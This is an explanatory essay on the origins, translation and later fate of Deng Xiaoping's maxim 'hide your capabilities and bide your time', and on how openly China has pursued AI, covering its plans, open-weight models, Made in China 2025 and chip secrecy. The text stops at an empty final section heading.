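# Deng Xiaoping's "hide your capabilities and bide your time" and China's approach to AI

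## What does the phrase mean, and did Deng say it?

"Hide your capabilities and bide your time" is the usual English translation of *taoguang yanghui* (韬光养晦), a Chinese foreign-policy maxim from the years after 1989 that most writers credit to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader at the time. People cite it in arguments about artificial intelligence as a reason to distrust modest Chinese statements, since a government that once resolved to hide its strength may be doing so again. Those arguments use three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, though the Chinese term for it can also mean "general-purpose AI". An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and test it. Export controls here are the US rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and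 the machines that make them.

### The setting, 1989 to 1991

In June 1989 the Chinese army put down the student-led protests around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, killing many people. The United States suspended arms sales and military visits within days, the European Community followed later that month, and the Group of Seven condemned China at its Paris summit in July. Zhang Qingmin, a Peking University professor, writes in a study of the policy, *「韜光養晦、有所作為」政策の含意とその意義* (張, 2009), that almost all contact with the major Western powers stopped, and that Western governments withheld funds and left signed trade agreements unimplemented. Over the same months the communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved, and China was the largest remaining communist state.

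Deng, who was 85 and about to retire, told his successors that unrest in the Soviet Union was certain and that the real question was whether China's own banner would fall. He proposed growing the economy and refusing to let anyone provoke China abroad.

According to Zhang, this meant in practice that China would not confront the West, make enemies of the new governments in Eastern Europe, take up the leadership of world communism that Moscow had given up, or lead any bloc. It would also set ideology aside in its relations with other states and stay out of regional conflicts. China abstained when the United Nations Security Council voted in 1990 to authorise force against Iraq. When the United States invaded Panama, the Foreign Ministry strongly condemned the invasion, but the government organised no mass marches like those it had held against American interventions in the 1960s.

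### Four characters with an older meaning

The four characters mean roughly to sheathe or conceal (*tao*), light (*guang*), to nourish (*yang*) and darkness (*hui*). *Diplomatic words of wisdom* (Yang, 2011) translates the phrase literally as "hide brightness, nourish obscurity". Yang Wenchang, a former vice foreign minister, traces the first half to Xiao Tong, a sixth-century prince who used it of sages withdrawing from public life. He dates the second half to the Song dynasty, some centuries later, when it referred to the self-cultivation of a person with something to accomplish. On this account, the phrase describes a scholar who leaves court, lives quietly and works hard.

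The phrase also has less innocent associations, with stories of deception and revenge. Few Chinese knew the expression before diplomats adopted it, according to Zhang, and one foreign-policy official explained it with an episode from the classic historical novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. The warlord Liu Bei, defeated and homeless, takes shelter with his rival Cao Cao and spends his days watering vegetables to appear unambitious. When Cao Cao remarks over wine that the two of them are the only heroes in the land, Liu Bei drops his chopsticks in alarm. He blames a clap of thunder, which makes him look like a coward, and later escapes and founds a kingdom. Zhang also cites the story of Goujian, the king of Yue who endured years of humiliation before taking revenge.

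Both origins are real, so etymology cannot settle what a Chinese leader meant by the phrase in 1990. Deng's own use of it is better evidence, but there is surprisingly little of it.

### From Deng's advice to a formula

The closest source for the phrase is a talk Deng gave to Party leaders on 4 September 1989. In the official English translation, published in *Selected Works of Deng Xiaoping, Volume III* (Deng, 1994), he summarised his view of the world in three sentences, saying that China should "observe the situation coolly", "hold our ground" and "act calmly". He then urged his listeners to "quietly immerse ourselves in practical work to accomplish something". These phrases later became associated with the maxim, but its four Chinese characters do not appear in the talk.

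On 24 December 1990, again speaking to the leadership, Deng rejected the wish of some developing countries that China become the leader of the Third World. "We can't afford to do it and besides, we aren't strong enough," he said. A few lines later he added that "we cannot simply do nothing in international affairs". The Chinese text of that passage contains *yousuo zuowei* (有所作为), "get some things done", a phrase later paired with the maxim.

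The four characters never occur in the *Selected Works*. In *中国外交における「韜光養晦」の再検討*, a re-examination of the maxim's place in Chinese diplomacy, Yamazaki (山﨑, 2018) found only one official publication that attributes them to Deng. This is the Party's chronology of his life, in an entry for April 1992. Deng says there that China must go on working quietly for some years before it can become a political force of any size, and that its voice in the world will then carry more weight. The entry postdates his southern tour, which ended on 21 February that year, though writers often link the remark to the tour.

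Deng therefore used *yousuo zuowei* in December 1990 and *taoguang yanghui* about sixteen months later. No published document shows him putting them together, but others did. The earliest use of the pair that Yamazaki could find in China's main academic database is in a 1994 article by Qu Xing, a professor at the Foreign Ministry's college. In December 1995 the foreign minister, Qian Qichen, told a ministry symposium on Deng's diplomatic thought that Deng had laid down a twenty-character strategy: observe calmly, respond with composure, hold our ground, *taoguang yanghui*, *yousuo zuowei*. Jiang Zemin, Deng's successor, used both phrases when he summarised Deng's foreign policy for China's ambassadors in August 1998.

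### Who made it a maxim?

Chinese officials usually say that Deng laid down the policy himself, dating it only to "the end of the 1980s or the beginning of the 1990s". Some accounts credit Jiang with the phrase in its present form. Yamazaki, building on earlier work by the scholar Li Yanming, argues that the Foreign Ministry and the Party theorist Zheng Bijian promoted it under Deng's name from about 1996, for their own reasons.

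Those reasons were domestic. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, nationalist feeling was strong, and the army and the Foreign Ministry disagreed over how hard to push. The ministry had to bargain with Washington and Tokyo and make concessions to enter the World Trade Organization, which exposed it to charges of weakness. Citing Deng's advice to be patient helped the ministry defend itself, especially because the saying was vague enough to fit almost any compromise. Yamazaki's strongest evidence is a 1994 reference work in which Qian wrote the entry on Deng's diplomatic thought. Qian's list of Deng's principles there includes making friends widely and never taking the lead, but it omits *taoguang yanghui*, which was central a year later.

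The phrase is also absent from Jiang's eulogy for Deng in 1997 and from the speech that Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, gave on the centenary of Deng's birth in 2004. As far as Yamazaki could establish, the Foreign Ministry's yearly survey of Chinese diplomacy has never used it either. He concludes that it was never the official policy of the whole Chinese state, but concedes that his evidence is circumstantial.

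That case is persuasive about how the phrase spread, but Yamazaki's own findings rule out the ministry having invented it. A writer connected with a Party school in Wuhan referred to a central policy of *taoguang yanghui* in May 1991. *The New York Times* briefly reported in September 1991 that Deng had used the phrase, and in November a Hong Kong magazine printed a 24-character version that it dated to the start of that year. A former Chinese diplomat recalled seeing the phrase even earlier, in a ministry report written about six months after the Tiananmen crackdown, though Yamazaki could not obtain the document. The claim for Jiang is weaker. He may have used the phrase in a speech in July 1991, but even that unconfirmed date is later than the Wuhan article.

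Most likely, Deng used the expression with small audiences and subordinates later turned it into a doctrine. Some doubt remains because the Party published the chronology in 2004, when the slogan was already famous. Also, Zheng Bijian praised *taoguang yanghui* as Deng's wise strategy in 1995, but the phrase does not appear in the 1993 Chinese edition of the *Selected Works*, which he had helped edit.

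The editors may have left the phrase out on purpose. Wang Jisi, a prominent Chinese scholar of international relations, has said that Deng meant the advice for senior officials and that it stayed within a small circle because outsiders could easily misread it. If the aim was secrecy, it soon failed. By 1996 the phrase appeared on the back cover of *China Can Say No*, a nationalist bestseller. Zhang argues that a government gives away a strategy of concealment by proclaiming it, just as Liu Bei would have given away his plan by announcing it to Cao Cao.

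### The quarrel over the English

The best-known translation comes from the Pentagon. Xiong Guangkai (熊, 2010) writes in *熊光凯:西方对中国韬光养晦一词翻译不准确* that the US Defense Department's 2002 report on Chinese military power, which he calls the first it made public, rendered the phrase as "hide our capabilities and bide our time". The reports for 2003 to 2007 and for 2009 used the same wording. Taipei Times (2009) quoted the Pentagon's version and took it to mean that China should "hunker down until it is strong enough to assert itself". An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, went further and matched Deng's maxim with "Hide a dagger in a smile", one of the Thirty-Six Stratagems, in which a commander lulls the enemy while preparing to strike.

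Xiong, a retired general, thought the Pentagon's wording was a distortion that fed talk of a Chinese threat. He was an awkward advocate for the harmless reading because he had long headed military intelligence, as the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Spy chief on Chinese threat* pointed out. The linguistic case was also less clear than he wished. China Daily (2009), reporting on his discussions with some of China's leading translators, noted that *yanghui* can mean "lying low and concealing one's true intentions".

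Two further objections appeared in the Chinese press in 2011. Yang recalled an American diplomat asking him when China would show the United States the blade it was keeping under the table. He replied in print that the phrase "has nothing to do with revenge or aggression" and suits a country whether it is doing well or in trouble. In *Context, not history, matters for Deng's famous phrase* (2011), Huang Youyi, then a senior official of the Translators Association of China, granted that some scholars find a strategic ruse in the classical usage. He argued that this is irrelevant because by the 1990s Chinese speakers used the phrase to mean "keep a low profile". He added that Chinese government agencies had always translated it that way, and that in a globalised economy everyone can see China's strengths and weaknesses anyway.

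Huang is right that current usage matters more than etymology. But an official translation is evidence of how a government wants foreigners to understand a phrase, and it would be the same whether or not the government had something to hide. His claim that China is too visible to conceal anything concerns whether concealment is possible, not what Deng advised. Zhang, who also objects to "bide our time" because it suggests a later attack, prefers "do not show off", a version offered by Chas Freeman, the American diplomat who interpreted for Richard Nixon in Beijing.

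### Low profile, hidden strength, hidden aims

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three kinds of conduct as one, though a government can do any of them without the others. A state keeps a low profile when it seeks little attention and claims no leadership, without misleading anyone about its strength or aims. It conceals ability when it keeps others from learning how strong it already is, and it conceals intent when it keeps them from learning what it is trying to achieve. The Pentagon's English translation describes concealing ability. Liu Bei gardened to conceal his intent, since Cao Cao already had a fair idea of his talents and wanted to know his plans.

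Deng's recorded words directly support the idea of keeping a low profile. In September 1989 he told the leadership, "The more developed we are, the more modest we should be." He also warned against boasting or criticising other countries without good reason. His refusal to have China lead the Third World also supports this idea.

Deng advised China to show its capabilities rather than hide them. In the same September talk he said that "under no circumstances should we show any weakness", because weakness invites aggression. He wanted large construction projects that would demonstrate China's confidence. In March 1990 he told Party leaders that China would be one of the poles of a multipolar world and "should not belittle our own importance", and a month later he cited steel output and successful satellite launches to a Thai businessman. These remarks make it unlikely that he wanted foreigners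 to underrate China.

Deng's intent is harder to judge. Speaking privately in September 1989, he predicted that a stable socialist China would have "tremendous influence" and that developed countries would grow more guarded as a result. He said China should keep them as friends while having "a clear understanding of what they are doing". This wary advice can be read as a sign of a hidden agenda, but Deng was open about the ambition itself. He told the Thai businessman that China would before long be an economic power as well as a political one, and that it would never seek hegemony. The Party published both conversations in a 1993 volume. Deng approved every text in it and many are excerpts, so the absence of a plan to deceive foreigners proves little. His warnings against looking weak are better evidence, because they directly contradict the idea of hiding strength.

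Deng's remarks support "bide our time" better than "hide our capabilities". In the 1992 remark, he said China would have a weightier voice after some years of quiet work. In December 1990 he gave two practical reasons for declining to lead, that China would lose most of its freedom of initiative and that it was not strong enough. The first reason could apply to a country of any size, but the second stops applying as the country grows. Even Yang, who denied that the low profile was a temporary stance, argued that it would last because China's level of development was still low.

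## Has China given up the low profile?

As China grew stronger, Deng's successors did not repudiate the maxim, but Hu Jintao added words to it. Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012, has mostly used other slogans.

### The official line from Jiang to Xi

Jiang Zemin passed on both halves of the formula, *taoguang yanghui* and "get some things done", but did not present the low profile as permanent. Rush Doshi, an American scholar of Chinese strategy, writes in Brookings' *Hu's to blame for China's foreign assertiveness?* that in their speeches Deng, Jiang and Hu all tied the policy to the "international balance of power". The policy could therefore change if that balance shifted.

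Hu revised the formula in July 2009, at a conference of several hundred ambassadors and officials in Beijing. Under the new version, China should "uphold" (*jianchi*) the low profile while "actively" (*jiji*) getting something accomplished. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's 11th Ambassadorial Conference Signals Continuity and Change in Foreign Policy*, which draws on interviews with Chinese officials and scholars, the wording caused a heated dispute and Hu himself decided to add "actively". He wanted China to help manage the global financial crisis and to build railways, roads and energy links with its neighbours. The leadership apparently also repeated Deng's old warnings against taking the lead.

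Officials kept the new formula out of public reports, though the phrase appeared in internal documents. They had done the same in 2006, when the leadership held a similar conference. According to the Jamestown Foundation, leaders thought that Westerners misread the phrase as a plan for domination, and they feared that nationalists at home would read it as passivity and press for a tougher policy. The phrase's absence from published speeches is therefore weak evidence that the Party has dropped it.

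Xi's best-known departure from Deng's phrase came on 24 October 2013, in a speech on relations with neighbouring countries. Scholars associate the speech with *fenfa youwei* (奋发有为), "strive for achievement", and often treat that phrase as the replacement for Deng's. The wording is milder in *Diplomacy with Neighboring Countries* (Xi, 2025), the official English translation of the speech's main points, where Xi tells officials to "work harder" at this diplomacy and to be "ever more active". He also credits Mao, Deng, Jiang and Hu with laying its foundations and promises continuity.

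Xi's proposals in the speech were less modest than the English verbs. He proposed a Silk Road Economic Belt, a Maritime Silk Road and an Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, all of which put China at the centre of regional projects. He also asked officials to explain Chinese policy clearly abroad and "make our voice heard", which is hard to reconcile with keeping a low profile.

A later conference covered all of China's civilian diplomacy, and an analysis from the Hoover Institution describes it as the successor to the 2013 meeting. Xi calls his general approach "major-country diplomacy with Chinese characteristics". He was still using the term in his 2023 Spring Festival speech, when he said that China had "vigorously advanced" this diplomacy and made many friends (*Full text of Xi Jinping's speech at 2023 Spring Festival gathering*). Deng also thought China was important, but he did not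 name its foreign policy after its rank.

### "Dare to fight"

On 6 March 2023 Xi offered a 24-character formula of his own. Moritz Rudolf, a fellow at Yale Law School, translated its ending as "dare to fight" and, NDTV reported, predicted that it would become China's new foreign-policy mantra. The official English in People's Daily Online's *China promotes healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2023) is similar, with Xi calling for calm, resolve, steady progress, active steps, unity and "the courage to fight".

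The 24-character list that Chinese writers attribute to Deng also begins with calm. It then includes hiding capabilities, keeping a low profile and never claiming leadership, while Xi's list includes none of these. But Xi was speaking to political advisers from business associations about difficulties at home as well as abroad, so it is a stretch to treat his remark as a foreign-policy doctrine.

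The translation is also disputed. Hall and Pu, in *Dare to Fight or Dare to Struggle?*, prefer "dare to struggle", because *douzheng* (斗争) is the word used in Chinese for Marx's "class struggle" and the Party applies it to campaigns against corruption and organised crime. They cite a line in Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress about strengthening "military struggles" in all directions. Taken literally, the line would mean that China was at war with nearly everyone, and the official English translation uses "military work". Hall and Pu are convincing on the meaning of the word, but China's own translators chose "fight" in 2023, so they were not softening this slogan for foreigners, as critics accuse them of doing with Deng's.

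### The argument among Chinese scholars

Chinese scholars were questioning the maxim well before Hu revised it. In the early 2000s Ye Zicheng of Peking University argued that it was too vague to guide a grand strategy and sounded sinister abroad. *Coping with a Conflicted China* (Shambaugh 2011) recounts that Ye wanted China to become more transparent instead of concealing its capabilities. His opponents replied that ambiguity was the wisest course at that stage of China's development. Both sides discussed the maxim as a choice about concealment, which weakens the case of Chinese officials who insist that it means only "keep a low profile".

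After 2008, the debate turned to how strong China had become. In *How Assertive Should a Great Power Be?*, Yan Xuetong, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, described a growing number of critics who thought Deng's doctrine was out of date. Yan was the best known of them. He argued that the low profile had suited China's position in the early 1990s, but that the country's international standing had since changed fundamentally and the policy would now only do harm. He thought a country of China's weight should act as a responsible great power.

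Jin Canrong of Renmin University told Shambaugh in January 2010 that everyone still accepted *taoguang yanghui* at the strategic level and that the disagreement was about tactics, with some people finding China too reactive. Yan was an exception, but Jin was describing the majority view. Later that year China's association of international relations scholars debated the maxim heatedly at its annual meeting in Lanzhou and decided to keep it.

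The scholars at the meeting drew nine recommendations from that decision, including avoiding confrontation with the United States, accepting the existing international system, refusing to lead an anti-Western camp, and learning to compromise on anything except national unification. They also recommended that China supply public goods, meaning benefits that other countries share, and use major world events to improve its image. None of the recommendations involved hiding China's strength or aims. The scholars understood the maxim as advice to show restraint, and they thought restraint was no less useful now that China had grown.

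Yan later claimed that events had proved him right. In *From Keeping a Low Profile to Striving for Achievement*, Yan (2014) reviewed China's foreign relations over the two years after 2012, when critics were predicting that an assertive policy would fail. He found that relations had improved on the whole. He concluded that striving for achievement did more than the low profile to create favourable conditions for China's "national rejuvenation". He reasoned that a rising state gains support by behaving morally, and that it has to be active to do so.

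Two years is a short time in which to test a grand strategy, and other Chinese scholars saw the same period differently. Bondaz's digest of the debate lists a September 2014 article by Wang Jisi, who warned in its title of a simultaneous "landslide" in relations with Washington and Tokyo, and a December 2014 article by Jin titled "We are only the United States of 1872". In *China Must Not Overplay its Strategic Hand*, Yan (2017) dated the move from the low profile to striving for achievement to 2012–14, but as its title indicates, he had also come to worry that a more active China would take on too much at once.

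### Did the financial crisis end it?

By Yan's dating, Xi made the change. Doshi, in *The Long Game*, a 2021 book based on a large collection of Party documents, dates it earlier and attributes it to a different cause. He argues that China's strategy depends on how powerful and threatening its leaders believe the United States to be. The Tiananmen crisis, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse led them to see the United States, until then almost an ally, as a powerful and hostile rival. They responded by keeping a low profile while "blunting" American influence in Asia. China acquired weapons that would make American intervention difficult, signed trade agreements that limited economic pressure, and joined regional bodies where it could stall American initiatives.

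Doshi argues that the 2008 financial crisis convinced China's leaders that the United States was weakening. He reads Hu's use of "actively" as the start of a second strategy, "building", in which China openly set out to create its own regional order. He sees a third, worldwide strategy beginning after Britain voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump was elected, both in 2016.

Some of Doshi's best evidence is about projects that people credit to Xi. In 2009 the leadership reportedly approved the refitting of an old Soviet aircraft carrier, and a Party research office proposed what became the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. In his Brookings essay, Doshi concedes that Xi, unlike Hu, declared an air defence zone over the East China Sea and built up and militarised islands in the South China Sea.

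Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, had already criticized an earlier version of this argument, which held that the crisis made China newly assertive in 2010. In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, Johnston (2013) complained that commentators rarely defined assertiveness. He proposed that diplomacy is assertive when it explicitly threatens another country with more serious consequences than before. By that standard, he found no general change across seven episodes that others had cited.

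At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, for example, observers remarked on Chinese diplomats' angry outbursts. The tone may have been new, but China's position of refusing emissions ceilings and strict outside checks had barely changed since the early 1990s. Johnston also pointed to harsher conduct in the past, such as the missile firings near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996 and the detention of an American aircrew in 2001. In 2010 China voted with the United States on 98 per cent of Security Council votes. Johnston found more assertive words and behaviour only in maritime disputes.

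His other objection bears directly on Doshi's theory. Johnston found no evidence that Hu, Xi or Dai Bingguo, the senior foreign-policy official of the time, believed that a major shift in power had taken place. Chinese think tanks debated the question from mid-2009 without settling it. In December 2010 the leadership authorised an essay by Dai that reaffirmed the main principles of Deng's strategy.

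*Debating China's Assertiveness* (2014), a reply in *International Security*, welcomed Johnston's study but called his definition too narrow. The objection is fair, because founding a bank or laying railways across a region threatens nobody and so would not count as assertive on Johnston's test, but it is what Doshi means by "building". The two scholars therefore disagree much less than they appear to.

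The remaining disagreement is about causes. Doshi had access to a volume of Hu's selected works published in 2016, three years after Johnston's article. It confirms that Hu changed the formula in 2009, and Doshi reports that Hu also called for a firmer line on territory. The evidence that a belief in American decline drove the change is weaker. Hu did say in 2009 that the prospect of a multipolar world had become clearer, but the Jamestown Foundation reports that the leadership had made no official judgment that American power was declining. The leadership had also turned down the Foreign Ministry's request for a larger policy conference that year because it thought the international situation had not changed dramatically since 2006.

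Doshi also gives too much weight to one half of Hu's sentence. He argues that Party texts treat the low profile and "accomplish something" as opposites, so that stressing one means departing from the other. But Hu stressed both, because he also told officials to "uphold" the low profile. That looks more like a compromise between factions or opinions than a decision to change course. The shift probably did begin before Xi, as Doshi argues, and was probably smaller in 2010 than it seemed, as Johnston argues. Even so, Xi's later actions at sea were more than a change of tone.

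### Calls for a return to caution

In 2018 the United States and China began a trade war, and Chinese officials played down their industrial plan, Made in China 2025. This gave critics a concrete reason to ask whether China had shown its ambitions too soon. The most prominent critic was Deng's eldest son, Deng Pufang. On 16 September he spoke to the China Disabled Persons' Federation as it re-elected him honorary chair, and the speech leaked. In *Deng Xiaoping's son urges China to 'know its place'*, Mai quotes him as saying that China should "keep a sober mind and know our own place". He also said that China should be neither overbearing nor self-belittling, and that its most important task was to deal with its own problems.

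UPI reported a suggestion that the speech was a veiled attack on Xi. Christopher Johnson, a China specialist whom Mai quotes, thought it was meant to encourage debate within the Party about current policy. Either way, Deng Pufang was asking for modesty and peaceful cooperation, not for China to hide its strength. His warning against self-belittlement echoes what his father told Party leaders in March 1990.

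Liberal critics inside China blame Xi more directly for damaging relations with Washington by giving up "hide and bide". The writer who reports this in The Geopolitics thinks the criticism is unfair, for much the same reasons as Doshi. It does not seem to have changed the official position. CSIS's *Central Conference on Work Relating to the Periphery Held in Beijing* records that in April 2025 Xi reaffirmed his 2013 guidelines and described China's ties with its neighbourhood as the strongest in modern times.

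### What "abandoned" can mean

People who say China has abandoned the maxim may mean that it has dropped the slogan, the restraint or the secrecy. The slogan has almost disappeared. Doshi found that Xi almost never used it, and that one of the few times he did, he called on China to "step out from" it. Internal documents may still contain the phrase, as they did in 2009, but Xi's remark makes it unlikely that the maxim still guides policy.

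China has given up much of the restraint, though not all at once or everywhere. Its government no longer avoids attention, having set up an international bank and called China a major country. Its conduct at sea became tougher under Hu and tougher again under Xi. But some of Deng's reasoning survives. In his 2013 speech, Xi, like Deng, made favourable external conditions for China's development a central aim of diplomacy.

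If Doshi is right, China hid its aims in Asia less after 2008, when it began to do openly what would earlier have alarmed its neighbours. That would not show that it had also become more candid about its abilities, because Hu's and Xi's formulas are about how much China should do abroad, not how much foreigners should know.

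## How openly has China pursued AI?

China's government openly announced its main ambition in AI in July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). It also called for military uses, such as helping commanders make decisions. In the same document, the government admitted that China trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

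### Plans and speeches since 2017

The Politburo, the Party's leading body of about two dozen people, holds regular study sessions. Xi has chaired two on AI. Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a government research academy, noted this in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. At the second, on 25 April 2025, Xi told his colleagues to face up to the areas where China lagged and to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software. State media published a summary of the session.

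The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 is mostly about putting AI to use. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to extend "AI+" across the economy and government. It also mentions AGI, as the Politburo did in April 2023 when it called for attention to AGI's development. Officials have therefore used the term publicly more than once, but it has two meanings in Chinese, so their aim is unclear.

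Chinese companies are more open about their aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea".

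Party journals also discuss how strong China already is in AI. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026), a survey by *Qiushi* and a government research institute, places China in the "first tier" of global AI development. Weeks later, Yang Jianlei (2026) listed China's weaknesses in a sister journal: it still depended on others for high-end chips to train models, foreign companies controlled the main software frameworks, and most of the field's theoretical breakthroughs had come from the West. Yang thought Chinese researchers were good at improving on established approaches and weaker at finding new ones. He counted the country's plentiful electricity, its factories and its data as strengths.

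China has also sought a leading role in governing AI. In July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the same year China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in the city. According to a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, China would provide developing countries with 5,000 training places over five years and give thirty of those countries a Chinese weather-warning system. In 1990, by contrast, Deng had told his successors that China lacked the means to lead the developing world.

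### Models that anyone can download

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then a leading American model, on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek released the model's weights under a licence that allows modification and published a paper on its training method. Other Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have also released open-weight models.

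State media advertise these releases. In August 2026, Chen and Gu's *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, in the Party-owned *Global Times*, presented Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the world's largest open model. Developers also promote open weights, partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

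An open-weight release shows what a model can do, but it does not reveal the training data, the chips used to develop the model, or the developer's unreleased work. Chinese companies have also kept some strong models closed. Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max, its largest model when it came out in September 2025, without publishing the model's parameters. This keeps competitors from getting the model itself, but paying customers can still find out what it can do.

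Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch combined scores from many benchmarks into an index and measured how long Chinese models took to match scores that American models had reached first. The estimate predates Kimi K3 and covers only models that outsiders can test, in both countries.

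### Made in China 2025

The best-documented case of Chinese officials going quiet about a technology policy is Made in China 2025, which predates all of these models. The State Council published it in May 2015 as a plan to catch up with foreign rivals in ten sectors, including robotics, aerospace and clean-energy cars. One goal was for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of basic core components and important materials by 2025. According to PBS's *Made in China 2025* (2019), the plan stood out because it aimed at global markets as well as the Chinese one.

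Washington took about three years to react to Made in China 2025. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative issued the report that began the trade war, which mentioned the plan 116 times. Eliot Chen's *"Made in China 2025" Unmade?*, a study for the research group MacroPolo, examines what happened next in the Chinese press. Chen collected every article he could find that mentioned the plan, from its first appearance in June 2014 to mid-2019. He found 2,542 in *People's Daily* and Xinhua, the two main official outlets, and 433 in five American publications.

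The two countries' coverage hardly overlapped in time. The Chinese outlets published more than 1,400 of their articles between 2015 and 2017, with a peak in the last quarter of 2015. The American publications published 17 from 2014 to 2017. American coverage peaked in the second quarter of 2018, ten quarters after the Chinese peak, and exceeded Chinese coverage for the first time that quarter.

Chinese coverage of the plan almost stopped on 17 May 2018. Chen counted only about 40 articles over the following year. Most were about new factories or schools, and more than a quarter were opinion pieces, many attacking American trade policy. Five discussed the plan in connection with Europe, including a report on a meeting between Xi and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Chen suggests that Beijing considered the name less sensitive there.

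A few weeks later, the Reuters article *Facing U.S. blowback, Beijing softens 'Made in China 2025' message* (Martina, Yao and Chen, 2018) reported that Xinhua had mentioned the plan more than 140 times in Chinese in the first five months of the year but not once since 5 June. This is consistent with Chen's data, which show a few articles after the May cut-off. Three state media journalists told Reuters that they had been instructed not to use the term, while two others had received no such instructions. The website China Digital Times published a leaked directive from the same month reminding editors of the ban.

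Chen attributes the ban to American pressure. In April the Trump administration had announced tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, and trade talks in early May had failed. In the week the coverage stopped, Trump said he would spare ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that faced ruin under American sanctions. The timing fits, but Chen acknowledges that it does not prove a cause. Washington also wanted an end to subsidies, and silence was not one of its main demands. Chen also tested whether hostile American coverage might have provoked the ban by scoring the emotional tone of each word in the American articles. The overall tone was still slightly positive after the March report, though negative articles had risen sharply from almost none. The method is crude because it ignores context and cannot detect irony or negation.

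The government kept pursuing the policy after its name disappeared from official media, an episode Chen calls a "concession in perception". On 28 May, eleven days after the cut-off, Xi said in a speech on innovation that "key core technology cannot be demanded, bought or begged". Official outlets kept using "indigenous innovation" about as often as before and used "core technology" somewhat more. In March 2019 the premier, Li Keqiang, left the plan out of his annual report for the first time since its launch, but PBS found that the government was still putting money into the same industries. The name began to reappear in official media after trade talks broke down that May.

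China still spoke openly about its AI ambitions. In October 2018, five months after the ban, Xi held his first Politburo session on AI and said that China should be among the leaders in AI research and technology.

The ban lowered the plan's profile but hid little, because the text remained public and foreign governments had already read it. Officials came closer to concealing intent in private. A Western diplomat told Reuters that some Chinese officials thought it had been a mistake to push the plan so publicly. "They won't stop doing it," the diplomat said. "The way they talk about it is changing." According to the diplomat, officials had begun describing the most controversial parts as mere proposals by academics. Academics had drawn up many of the detailed market-share targets, but the 70 per cent goal was in the State Council's own document.

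Martina and colleagues wrote that China had long held to Deng's maxim, which they gave as "Hide your strength, bide your time". They did not report any official citing it to explain the ban. The closest thing in their article is a *Global Times* editorial that called China "overconfident" about its technology and urged prudence in boosting citizens' confidence.

### Travel, chips and suppliers

Secrecy about AI has been narrower than the ban on mentioning Made in China 2025, but in some ways stricter. At the end of February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities on their return. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information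 about China's progress. They also feared that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as they believed it had done in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request. Only the first fear is about concealing ability. *The Information* reported in March that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

Chinese companies have been most secretive about making chips. When Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023, it did not say what processor was inside. The Canadian firm TechInsights took a phone apart and found an advanced chip made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. American export controls were supposed to prevent SMIC from making such chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported on a more ambitious project in Shenzhen. Former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that alone sells the machines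 for printing the most advanced chips, had helped build a prototype of such a machine, though it had not yet produced a working chip. Some recruits worked under false names and carried identity cards in those names. In both cases the people involved hid what they could do, although Xi and the State Council had been publicly calling for Chinese-made chips for years.

Huawei has since become more open about its AI chips. In September 2025, after years of saying little about them, it announced which ones it planned to release over the next three years.

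People disagree about which chips DeepSeek has and how it got them. The company wrote in December 2024 that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and that the final run cost about $5.6 million. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with export controls, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of the more powerful H100s and could not discuss them because of the controls. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated a similar total but thought it was a mix of different chips, many of them legal to buy.

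These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a company can truthfully describe the chips behind one training run without mentioning the others it owns. DeepSeek later disclosed, alongside a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, that it had also used older A100 chips for early experiments.

American officials have made more serious accusations. One told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The official said DeepSeek would probably remove technical traces of the chips. Neither official published evidence. If the officials are right, DeepSeek hid the source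 of its computing power while letting anyone test its models.

### What officials say about danger

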